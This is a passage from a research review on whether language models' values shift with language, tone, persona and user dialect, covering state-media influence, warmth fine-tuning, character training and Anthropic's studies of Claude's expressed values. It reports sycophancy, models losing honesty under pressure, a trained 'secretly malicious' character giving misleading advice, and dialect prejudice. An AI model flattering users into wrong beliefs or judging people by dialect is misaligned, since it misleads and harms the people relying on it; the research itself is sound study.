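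The researchers also told the models to adopt political personas, which provide a positive control. Without a persona, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic scale, where negative numbers are left-wing. It scored −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. The effect of language is small compared with that 14-point range. The personas also usually kept their relative positions in every language, so a model told to be a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that corner of the compass than to the authoritarian right. This stability is in the order of personas within a model, whereas GYROval's is in the order of models.

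The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the centre whichever persona it had. Its individual answers were no more consistent than chance, so its central position did not reflect moderate views. It would pass a test of invariance across languages, but so would a model that answered at random.

Debevc and colleagues suggest that the models apply largely the same political ideas in every language, and that translation and word choice change the score slightly. Their results fit this account, but testing whether a model represents those ideas in the same form across languages requires studying its activations.

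### State media in the training data

The best evidence that a model's answers differ in substance between languages concerns governments. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments that control the media already influence language models, because the models learn from what those media publish. Their six studies trace this influence from the training data to the answers users see.

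The first study looked for Chinese state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. The researchers compared five-word sequences and matched 3.1 million Chinese documents to text the state had scripted or curated. That is 1.64% of the Chinese documents, a rate about 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. A model trained on little else about an institution will probably repeat much of that text.

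Unlike CulturaX, the training data of commercial models is mostly not public, so in the second study the researchers gave these models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models produced the expected ending 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from ordinary web text. This suggests that they had seen the state's wording in training.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by training an open model, Llama-2-13b, on additional state-coordinated documents. After training on as few as 6,400 of them, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time on questions in Chinese. The effect spread to other languages and was strongest in those with writing systems similar to that of Chinese.

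Two further studies compared commercial models' answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators, who did not know which language an answer came from, rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern held in a separate test where other language models judged answers to real users' questions. It was stronger in larger models and also appeared in answers to questions about Russia and North Korea.

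The last study covered 37 countries where one language is dominant. In countries with little media freedom, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Where the media were freest, the answers differed little between languages, and in some cases the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

The retraining experiment is the best evidence that the gap doesn't simply reflect a more polite style of writing about officials in Chinese. It compares two versions of a model that answer in the same language, so the conventions of Chinese are the same for both. Chinese politeness also can't explain why the effect spread to other languages. The 37-country comparison makes it unlikely that models describe governments more favorably whenever they write in a language other than English.

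The gap is also substantive by the tests an auditor would apply to the bakery replies. Suppose someone asks whether a country's legislature can restrain its leaders. One answer is that it supervises them closely, and the other is that it almost never votes against them. The first could be false while the second is true, and they would leave a reader with different beliefs about who holds power. Even if both answers were entirely true, leaving out the voting record would mislead the reader in the same way as Grice's tutor, who praises only a student's handwriting.

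Rating which answer is more favourable doesn't separate differences in substance from differences in tone, because an answer could be rated higher for making a false claim, omitting a criticism or using warmer adjectives. To find out how much of the gap is substance, an auditor would have to list the claims in each answer and compare them.

It is also unclear how much of the gap in commercial models comes from state media in particular. Independent writers in China also work under censorship, so models could learn a favourable view from their writing too. The retraining experiment used a fairly small model from 2023. The 37-country result is a correlation, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge, and countries without a free press differ from the rest in many other ways.

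These findings are compatible with the Swiss ones. German- and French-speaking Switzerland both have a free press, so a theory based on media control would not predict a large political gap between a model's German and French answers.

### Three explanations for a gap

Poor translation is the first thing to rule out. A translator could turn "Can the shop afford this rent?" into the Hindi for "Can the shop pay this rent?" A shop with some savings can pay a ruinous rent for several months, so a model could answer no to the English question and yes to the Hindi one without contradicting itself. Such errors are easy to miss in a large set of questions. In GYROval, the Russian scenarios had on average 89% as many words as the English ones, but one had only 31% as many, so part of its text may be missing.

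Poor translation can also hide a real difference between languages. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, put statements from an online debating site to two American and two Chinese models in English and Chinese. They scored the answers on six cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy, and found that language made no significant difference in most cases. But they translated the statements with Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked the translations. Mistakes could have raised some scores and lowered others, leaving the average unchanged. One dimension also had only 24 relevant statements, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

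Researchers can check whether translation explains a difference between languages by having two people independently translate each question, for example from English into Hindi. If the model's answers to the two Hindi versions differ as much as its Hindi and English answers do, the wording is probably responsible. Researchers can avoid translation by collecting material separately in each language, as Anthropic did when it studied Claude's conversations in 20 languages, but then the questions may differ.

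The effect of a model's weaker ability in a language is harder to isolate. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 4,750 questions and answers on public issues in 14 languages. Native speakers labelled each answer as appropriate or inappropriate by the values it expressed, and the models had to match these labels. Ten leading models, given only a definition of appropriate values, averaged between about 69% and 76% accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 83% in Spanish and 57% in Chinese. About 65% of the answers were inappropriate, so a model that labelled every answer inappropriate would have scored about 65% overall.

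A simple lack of ability in Chinese can't explain GPT-5.2's results. When the researchers gave it a checklist of possible faults, its accuracy rose to 79% in Chinese, making Chinese its best language, and fell to 68% in Spanish. The checklist made GPT-5.2 much more likely to reject an answer, which probably helped in some languages and hurt in others. The researchers had also collected the questions separately in each language, so some sets may have been harder than others.

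A deeper problem with using the benchmark to measure ability is that a model can understand an answer perfectly and still disagree with native speakers about whether the answer's values are appropriate. Chen and colleagues give the example that people in the United States may see an LGBT issue as a matter of individual rights, while people in many Arab countries see a breach of traditional morality. A model that applied the same view in every language would lose marks in some of them for being consistent.

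When Chen and colleagues examined the languages and topics on which four models did worst, they found that some of the errors came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 treating ordinary local conventions of argument as ideological indoctrination. If an auditor uses a model to score replies in many languages, that model could make a similar mistake and report a change in values when only the style of argument is unfamiliar.

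An auditor can separate ability from values by asking questions that have a known answer and don't involve values. For the bakery, the auditor might ask in Hindi what share of sales would go to rent, and how much would be left if sales fell by a tenth. If the model answers correctly but still encourages the owner to sign, poor comprehension probably isn't the reason. Asking the same question several times also helps, because a model that barely understands it will often give inconsistent answers. But stable answers don't prove that the model understands. Llama's yes votes in Italian were stable, yet they were almost certainly not political judgments.

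Different commitments become the most likely explanation only when the gap survives these checks. It should persist when a second translator writes the questions and when the auditor reverses them. It should also be confined to certain subjects. If a model favours only one government, it has learned something about that government rather than a habit of agreeing with every proposal in one language. The findings about state media fit this pattern best, and they are the only ones here that include an experiment on the cause.

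### People who answer in a foreign language

People's moral choices also vary with language, though they don't seem to have a separate set of values for each one. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. People were more willing to push him when they read the dilemma in a foreign language than in their own. When they could save the five by flipping a switch, which would still kill one person, the language made little difference.

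Spanish speakers reading English and English speakers reading Spanish both became more willing to push. If the change came from the values of each language's culture, the two groups should have moved in opposite directions. Costa and colleagues propose instead that using a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to harming someone directly. Later meta-analyses, including one by Circi and colleagues in 2021, support a foreign-language effect, although its size varies between studies.

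Language models may show something similar for a different reason. Developers do much of their fine-tuning in English, so the caution a model learns from it might carry over only partly to other languages. The model would then give worse advice in Hindi without having absorbed any distinctively Hindi view of business.

An auditor could look for this by testing more than two languages. If a model warns the bakery's owner in English but is less cautious in Hindi, Swahili and Czech, its training probably carried over poorly to other languages, and more fine-tuning in those languages may solve the problem. If it is less cautious only in Hindi, the cause is more likely the Hindi text it learned from or the translation.

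## Changing the model's tone and measuring what else changes

Besides rewording or translating questions, researchers can keep them fixed and change the model's tone, either by fine-tuning it on friendlier replies or by giving it a different system prompt. If the model's judgments don't depend on its tone, a warmer version should get the same questions right.

### Training five models to be warmer

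Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026). They started with 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users, containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to make each reply warmer while preserving its exact meaning, content and factual accuracy, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models on the warmer replies: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models came across as warmer.

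Before and after this training, the researchers asked each model 500 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 500 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 500 medical questions (MedQA) and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text, and the originals got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four tasks, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points in a regression that adjusted for model and task. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is well above these averages and probably describes the worst conditions, so 7.4 is the safer figure to quote.

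The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a summary with the same title, gives examples of the errors. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, a warm model might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, it might begin, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together." That opening presents a settled question as open, without stating anything false.

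To measure sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues added a wrong belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than that of the originals. But the gap was 6.8 points even when the user expressed no belief or emotion, so much of the lost accuracy is not sycophancy in the strict sense of agreeing with the user.

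The gap between warm and original models also depended on what users wrote about themselves. It grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points when they said they were sad, and shrank to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference. When users expressed both emotion and a wrong belief, the gap was 12.1 points. A bakery owner who writes that they are miserable in their current job and sure the rent is fine would roughly fit this last case.

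The training changed more than tone in the narrow sense. The rewritten replies showed more empathy, used "we" and informal language more often, and validated more of what the user had said. Even if each reply kept its facts, training on thousands of them could teach a model to reassure whoever is writing. That would be a change in priorities, which fits Nussbaum's view that a style can express a sense of what matters.

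### What the controls rule out

A general loss of ability or of safety training during fine-tuning does not explain the results, at least in the four larger models. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on two standard benchmarks, MMLU for broad knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics. The warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. This suggests that the warm models still had most of their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

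Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies were slightly more likely to be wrong. After the researchers adjusted for length, warm training still raised the error rate by 7.0 points, so length explains very little of the effect.

The most informative control used the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Three models trained on these replies did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The harm from fine-tuning on these conversations therefore depends on the tone of the replies. But training a model to be concise may help it answer factual questions, which could hide some damage from the conversations themselves.

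Finally, the researchers gave three of the original models a system prompt asking for warmth. Accuracy often fell again, though the effect was generally smaller and less consistent. When users stated wrong beliefs, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. Asking for warmth can therefore reduce accuracy without any change to a model's weights.

### Is warmth to blame?

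Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data is the main cause of these declines. They point out that a fair test needs models trained on the same conversations with the original replies. They rebuilt the data set at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. The plain version kept the original replies. For the warm version, they rewrote every reply using the instructions from the Nature study. The adaptive version matched the tone to the subject: direct for facts and mathematics, firm for correcting users' mistakes, professional for medicine and refusals, and warm for personal troubles.

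They fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table gives the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points, on three benchmarks that both studies used.

| Model | TruthfulQA, plain | TruthfulQA, warm | TriviaQA, plain | TriviaQA, warm | MedQA, plain | MedQA, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9 | −9 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −3 | −4 |
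| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | −3 | −2 | −14 | −5 | −10 | −9 |

Both kinds of training reduced accuracy every time. The warm models were less accurate than the plain ones in four of the nine comparisons, more accurate in four and the same in one. Someone who compared only the warm models with the originals would have blamed warmth for losses that plain training also caused.

This is a serious objection, but it doesn't fully explain the Nature result. If the conversations alone were responsible, the cold models should have got worse too, and mostly they did not. Shi and colleagues don't address the cold models in their argument. They also trained their own models more heavily, with about five times as many passes through each conversation and twice the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Training that heavily on old ChatGPT replies could have done damage that the lighter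 training in the Nature study did not.

The two studies also asked their questions differently. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leaves little room for a warm tone to affect the answer. The warm models in the Nature study also did about as well as the originals on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and made their extra errors in free text. The test of sycophancy in the reply had little room to show an increase from warm training, because Llama chose the answer matching the user's stated opinion 96% of the time before any fine-tuning.

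Some results in the reply support the original finding. Replacing a prompt that asked for plain, accurate answers with the warm system prompt from the Nature study lowered Llama's accuracy from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 43% to 22% on a test of medical reasoning. But its mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, possibly because the long prompt helped it organise its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy in mathematics as prompts became warmer, but a prompt that limited warmth to emotional subjects avoided most of the loss.

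The researchers then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the benchmarks more closely. Warm training on these examples lowered scores by at most 2 points on TruthfulQA and 4 in mathematics. Honesty on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states when asked separately, fell by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. Models trained on adaptive replies scored 15, 29 and 7 points higher than the warm ones. The test has only 125 questions, so the 7-point difference could be noise, but the other two are less likely to be. The adaptive replies differed from the warm ones in more than tone, because a firm reply corrects the user and a warm one might not.

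The reply did not find that emotion made warm models especially unreliable. The researchers added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to 1,664 questions and tested the original, warm and adaptive versions of Llama and DeepSeek. Honesty on MASK rose in all six versions, while accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five. The original Llama's accuracy fell most, from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services when they had asked a medical question. The warm Llama's accuracy fell by only 4 points.

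The reply therefore narrows the first finding but doesn't refute it. Uniform warmth can make a model's free-text answers less accurate, but how much depends on the training data, the model and the question. The reply also shows that a study of tone needs a plain-toned control as well as a cold one. Ibrahim and colleagues had already written that other ways of making models warm might have different effects, and suggested training on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

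### Scoring sycophancy and coldness separately

All five models in the Nature study date from 2024, and its main tests were single questions. Such benchmarks also can't show whether a model that stops flattering people has started to ignore them. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less sound. A friendly tone alone never meets these conditions. The researchers have tried the rule on only 48 examples, but it distinguishes the good casual reply about the bakery from the one that calls a weak plan sound.

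*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar separation to eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A simulated user sends five messages, adapting to each reply while pressing for a preferred answer. In one scenario, a team lead wants a complaint accusing a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose, but has no evidence of intent. A reply can fail by endorsing the accusation or by ignoring the team lead's frustration, and the benchmark scores these failures separately.

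Another model judges each conversation. For sycophancy, it finds the strongest sentence in the user's favour and checks whether deleting it would change the recommendation. If not, the failure is minor. For coldness, it ignores the warm phrases and checks whether the rest still responds to what the person shared. Both tests assess more than surface tone, as an audit must. The judge's scores matched human scores about as well as people's scores matched one another.

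With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations. Seven of them failed on coldness in no more than 5.5%. The eighth, Grok 4.6, was the least sycophantic and by far the coldest, failing on coldness in 26%. Of the sycophantic failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would miss most of them.

A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model but also made every model colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy fell from 64% to 7%, while its coldness rose from 5.5% to 42%. GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy fell from 27% to 3%, and its coldness rose from 1% to 15.5%. A third prompt, tested on four models, kept the rules about holding a position but replaced the neutral tone with moderate warmth and added an instruction to acknowledge what the user had shared. It cut sycophancy by about half or more from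 the ordinary level, and coldness almost disappeared.

So models can be both warm and reasonably candid when a prompt asks for both. But all four models were 5 to 18 points more sycophantic with the third prompt than with the accuracy prompt. This is the closest result in current models to the one in Nature, because the rules on holding a position stayed the same while the tone became warmer. The added instruction to acknowledge feelings also changes what the replies contain, so this isn't a pure test of tone. The researchers also tuned the third prompt on their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

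### Giving the model a persona

A persona usually changes more than warmth. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) created 500 personas by combining age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. They assigned these to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked who was to blame in 131 Reddit disputes that had divided human readers. Scores ran from 1 (the narrator was firmly to blame) to 5 (the other people were), and human opinion averaged 3.

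Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas most, while social class had no significant effect. But GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a persona and below 3 with every group of personas, so the personas changed how much it blamed the narrator on average but not which side it leaned towards.

Casting the model as a participant had a larger effect. GPT-4o averaged 2.72 as an observer with a persona, 3.30 when told to imagine it was the narrator, and 1.82 when told it was the narrator's opponent. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.71, 3.83 and 2.28 in the same conditions. In both roles, the models shifted blame to the other side. Some of Llama's variation is unrelated to morals, since reversing the order of the two options moved its average from 2.71 to 3.05.

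These results don't show that changing a model's manner changes its values. A model prompted to play someone authoritarian and disagreeable is following instructions when it judges differently. Age and country are more worrying because they don't specify a moral view. Older personas blamed the narrator slightly more than younger ones, and Chinese personas more than French ones. The models were probably drawing on associations in their training data, so a company that makes its chatbot sound like a 60-year-old may also make its advice slightly harsher.

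### Does a trained character go deeper than manner?

A persona set by a prompt can disappear when the prompt is removed, so developers also train characters into a model's weights. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of this method in *Open Character Training*. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, such as sarcastic, poetic, loving or secretly malicious. A larger model then answered a set of prompts while following these statements, and the researchers trained three small models to prefer its answers to their own. They then trained each small model further on 12,000 texts it had written in character, including descriptions of itself and conversations with itself.

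The researchers tested how deeply the models had adopted the character in three ways. In one test, they told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice, and another model judged from the reply which trait it had picked. They did this rather than ask the models to describe themselves because such reports often fail to match behaviour. They used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits. Training on the loving character made the three models' rankings more alike, raising the average correlation from 0.44 to 0.87. It also made the models avoid traits opposed to that character that the written statements had never mentioned.

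In another test, the models were told to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves, and a classifier then tried to identify the character from the reply. Models given a character only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models more often stayed in character. In the third test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more." The classifier's score for recognising the character, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen.

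These tests show that a character persists, which is one part of what makes something a commitment. But the classifier would also give full credit to a persistent manner, such as continuing to write in metaphors under pressure. Maiya and colleagues give an example in which differently trained versions of Llama are asked where to buy steroids. The caring, casual, poetic and sarcastic versions all decline, and the researchers describe this as a change of manner over content. Showing that the loving character has different values would require cases where it recommends something different, such as withholding a useful warning to spare a friend's feelings.

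The general benchmarks hint at such a change in one model. The loving version of Qwen scored 47.4% on TruthfulQA, down from 54.7%, although the loving Llama lost only half a point and the loving Gemma gained 2.7. The malicious character lowered all three models' scores by 8 to 19 points. Its written statements called for subtly misleading advice, so that loss came from the content of the training, not its tone.

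### When the user's style changes

A user's style can also affect a model's judgment. The method for testing this comes from sociolinguistics. In 1960, researchers played listeners recordings of the same passage in different accents or languages and asked what the speakers were like. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) adapted this method for language models by showing them texts in African American English and Standard American English and asking them to judge the writers. In one version of the test, the texts were translations of each other, so only the dialect differed.

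The models associated the African American English texts with more negative traits, such as laziness, and the dialect also affected their decisions about jobs and criminal cases. When asked directly about African Americans, the same models mostly gave favourable descriptions. An auditor who relied on those descriptions would have concluded that the models were not prejudiced.

Later tests have reproduced the bias against the dialect but not the favourable attitudes. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same method on models trained with human feedback and found negative associations both when the prompt named the racial group and when it only used the dialect.

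In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. Each pair consisted of a tweet in African American English and an annotator's translation into the standard dialect. When rating each tweet separately, the models scored the standard version more favourably on nearly every trait. The gap was largest for traits such as articulateness (a moderate 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations) and negligible for determination.

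When the models saw both tweets together, the gaps generally grew, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Labelling the dialects widened these gaps further in two of the three models. Training Llama to give both versions the same score reduced the gap for about half of the traits when Llama rated tweets separately, but had mixed effects when it compared them. A test that shows a model one message at a time could therefore underestimate the bias of a system that ranks job applicants or borrowers.

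Calling a tweet unsophisticated could be a judgment of its wording, but a lower rating for intelligence is harder to excuse when the two tweets mean the same thing. African American English is also a dialect with its own grammar, so the results don't show how models treat people who just write casually. For the bakery, an auditor would need to vary dialect and register separately, and check both the lease advice and any judgment of the owner.

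### What a change of tone can reveal

Experiments like these can show whether a particular way of changing a model's tone also changes the substance of its answers. Results have varied even on a single benchmark, TruthfulQA. Warm fine-tuning lowered scores by 8.4 points in the Nature study. In the reply, it lowered them no more than plain training on the same conversations did, and training a loving character lowered the score of one of three models. The researchers scored answers in different ways, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but anyone claiming that warmth makes models less truthful needs to specify how the model was made warm and how the questions were asked.

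An auditor also can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model has lost a belief or stopped expressing it. The warm models' good scores on general benchmarks and lower honesty scores on MASK both suggest that much of the knowledge was still there. An auditor could check by asking a warm model for a probability as well as advice, as in the bakery case.

Most of the tests of warmth had factual answers, so they provide little evidence about whether a warmer model gives more weight to comfort or less to fairness when both are defensible. Behaviour alone also can't show whether tone and values are separate inside the network. When both change, the training examples may have changed them at the same time, and when only tone changes, a different set of examples might still have changed values too. A developer has to test its new, friendlier model to find out whether it still warns the bakery's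 owner about the rent.

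## Values expressed in real conversations and in choices

Researchers have to study real conversations to learn which values people meet when they use a chatbot for their own purposes, because experiments with fixed questions don't show this. In real conversations, the problems and facts vary from one user to the next. Anthropic has done two such studies with Claude, the first to list the values that appear in its replies and the second to compare them across models and languages.

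### A catalogue of expressed values

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply depended more on interpretation than on facts. They defined a value as a consideration about what is good or ought to be done that guides how a model reasons about or settles on a response. To protect users' privacy, they had a Claude model read the conversations and name the values it found. If someone complained that their job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

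The result was a list of 3,307 values, with an average of four per conversation. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time. The most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Professionalism, clarity and thoroughness describe how Claude does a job at least as much as what it cares about. A reviewer who agrees that a reply is clear is judging the writing, so the 98.8% accuracy rate doesn't show that the labels separate values from style.

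Claude often repeated values its users had expressed, such as authenticity. This is weak evidence of a commitment, because Claude might have repeated a different value just as readily. Conversations in which Claude holds to a value the user opposes are more informative, as when it appealed to honesty in answering users who favoured deception. But Claude strongly resisted the user in only 3.0% of conversations, so most of the data come from exchanges that did little to test its values.

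### Four axes and twenty languages

Anthropic built its July 2026 study on this list. The researchers grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones. They then sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task. The sample covered three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most used languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. For every conversation, a Claude model marked each of the 339 values as present or absent. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so the researchers could adjust for all three.

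Finally, they looked for values that tended to appear together and reduced the labels to four axes. Each axis runs between two groups of values, and a conversation's position on it depends on which group Claude expressed more.

| End of axis | Labels that contribute most | Languages furthest towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Accommodation, adaptability | Arabic |
| Caution | Responsible communication, responsibility | English |
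| Warmth | Positive framing, warmth | Hindi, Arabic |
| Rigor | Rigor, accuracy | English, Russian |
| Depth | Nuance, depth and substance | English |
| Brevity | Brevity, respect for preferences | Arabic |
| Candor | Intellectual honesty, honesty | Dutch |
| Execution | Results orientation, optimization | Indonesian |

Languages differed most on warmth against rigor. They differed least on deference against caution and on depth against brevity.

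The differences between models were small. Opus 4.7 was the furthest from average, at 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and 0.23 towards depth. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.17 towards warmth and 0.14 towards deference. The widest gap between two models in these figures is therefore 0.38 standard deviations, between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on the axis from deference to caution. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. The choice of model accounts for only about 3% of the variation on that axis.

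It is unclear which model leans furthest towards rigor. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 does, but its figures put Opus 4.6 at 0.10 standard deviations in that direction. The three models contributed equally, so their positions should average about zero, which would put Opus 4.7 at only about 0.07.

The four axes together capture 15% of the variation in the labels. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report on the study, explains that the 15% is of the variation left after adjusting for task, topic and user values. It isn't the share that language or model explains. If the 339 labels varied equally and independently, any four of them would capture just over 1%, so the axes do reflect real patterns. But they miss the other 85%, so two models could match on all four axes and still differ on a value that matters to an auditor.

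### What the warmth scores measure

"Brevity" and "positive framing" are among the labels with the largest weights on their respective axes, though many people would call them style. Like warmth and hedging in everyday speech, each label can cover changes in both manner and substance. A reply to the bakery's owner might get the "brevity" label because it has no headings or because it leaves out the rent. It might get the "positive framing" label because it opens with a compliment or because it describes a ruinous lease as a challenge.

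Anthropic's descriptions of the behaviour behind the scores also mix style with substance. In Hindi and Arabic, warmth included polite language, humour and affirmation of people's ideas and work. Politeness and humour need not change the model's assessment of an idea, but affirming the idea is an assessment. At the other end of the scale, rigor in English and Russian meant challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence, so a reader who gets fewer corrections loses substance.

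The axis can't distinguish a reply that has gained warmth from one that has lost rigor. Suppose, as a simplification, that a reply's score is its number of warmth labels minus its number of rigor labels. A Russian reply with one warmth label and three rigor labels scores −2. A Hindi reply with three of each scores 0, and so does a Hindi reply with one of each. The first Hindi reply makes every correction the Russian one does and is friendlier. An auditor would worry only about the second, which drops two of those corrections. The Decoder reports that more warmth tended to go with less rigor across the whole sample, so some of the shift towards warmth may well involve lost rigor. To find out how much, an auditor would have to compare the rigor labels on their own across languages.

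Anthropic supports the method by noting that its results match what people already thought of the models. Users had remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. The Decoder points out that a match with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check. These matches also mostly support the scores as a measure of manner, because people form such impressions from tone and hedging.

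The Decoder reports that Anthropic says it is only describing normative patterns in Claude's responses, not attributing values to Claude as an agent. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, which compares the values that people and language models appeal to in debates on 60 topics. The models appealed to at least as broad a range of values as the human debaters, but spread their appeals more thinly within each speech. The researchers did not treat these appeals as evidence of a model's or a human debater's moral commitments, because the same speaker would appeal to freedom on one side of a motion and to safety on the other.

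### Claude as the labeller

According to The Decoder, Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, so one of the three models under study classified its own replies as well as the others'. If it fails to recognize some kinds of flattery, the labels will omit them. Comparisons between languages are even more vulnerable, because the labeller might interpret the same manner differently in each. Hindi, for example, has several words for "you" and an honorific, "ji", that speakers add to names out of ordinary courtesy. A labeller that took these forms as signs of warmth would rate Hindi replies as warmer than English ones even if the advice and the friendliness were the same. Claude Opus 4.6 has made a similar mistake, judging ordinary local ways of arguing to be ideological indoctrination.

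Anthropic checked the labels by manual review and by testing 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out some bias between languages. A translated English conversation may keep English manners and contain few of the courtesies that a Hindi speaker would expect, so the labeller could pass this test and still misread conversations that began in Hindi. Hindi speakers could help check for this by labelling original Hindi replies without seeing Claude's labels, and by saying which courtesies they would notice only if they were missing.

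### Unmatched conversations

Anthropic suggests that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who showed Claude the same business plan might form different views of how good it is. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not test it, because its Hindi and Russian speakers brought different plans.

Adjusting for the task and the topic doesn't remove this problem. Suppose every conversation has the same task and topic, and Claude encourages 80% of people with sound plans and 20% of people with weak ones, whatever language they use. If 70% of the plans in Hindi and 40% of those in Russian are sound, Claude will encourage 62% of the Hindi speakers (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and 44% of the Russian speakers (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2). This 18-point gap comes entirely from differences in the quality of the plans. Such differences could also hide a real bias by cancelling it out.

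The user's style is another possible cause. The adjustments cover what users asked for and what they valued, but not whether they wrote casually or formally. One of Sonnet 4.6's distinctive habits is to mirror the user's tone and formality. If Hindi speakers tend to write to Claude more playfully than Russian speakers do, Claude could be mirroring users in the same way in both languages and still respond differently. Anthropic lists differences in users' tone and style among the influences it would like to study next.

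Anthropic is also unsure how much of the variation is desirable. Conversational norms differ between languages, and Claude may be adapting to them, as a good adviser would. Claude may also behave more as intended in languages with plenty of training data, in which case speakers of other languages get worse service. The constitution doesn't say how Claude's values should vary between languages, and Anthropic has not yet studied which differences users want or how the existing ones affect them.

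A matched study can remove some of these uncertainties. Wang (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about the same 14 social and political topics in 16 languages, producing about 74,000 passages. For each combination of model, language and topic, Wang used the passages for and against a position to define a scale, then measured where the model's supposedly neutral passages fell on it. Both ends of the scale are in the same language, so that language's general level of politeness should affect them about equally. Prompt language explained roughly five times as much of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell as the choice of model did.

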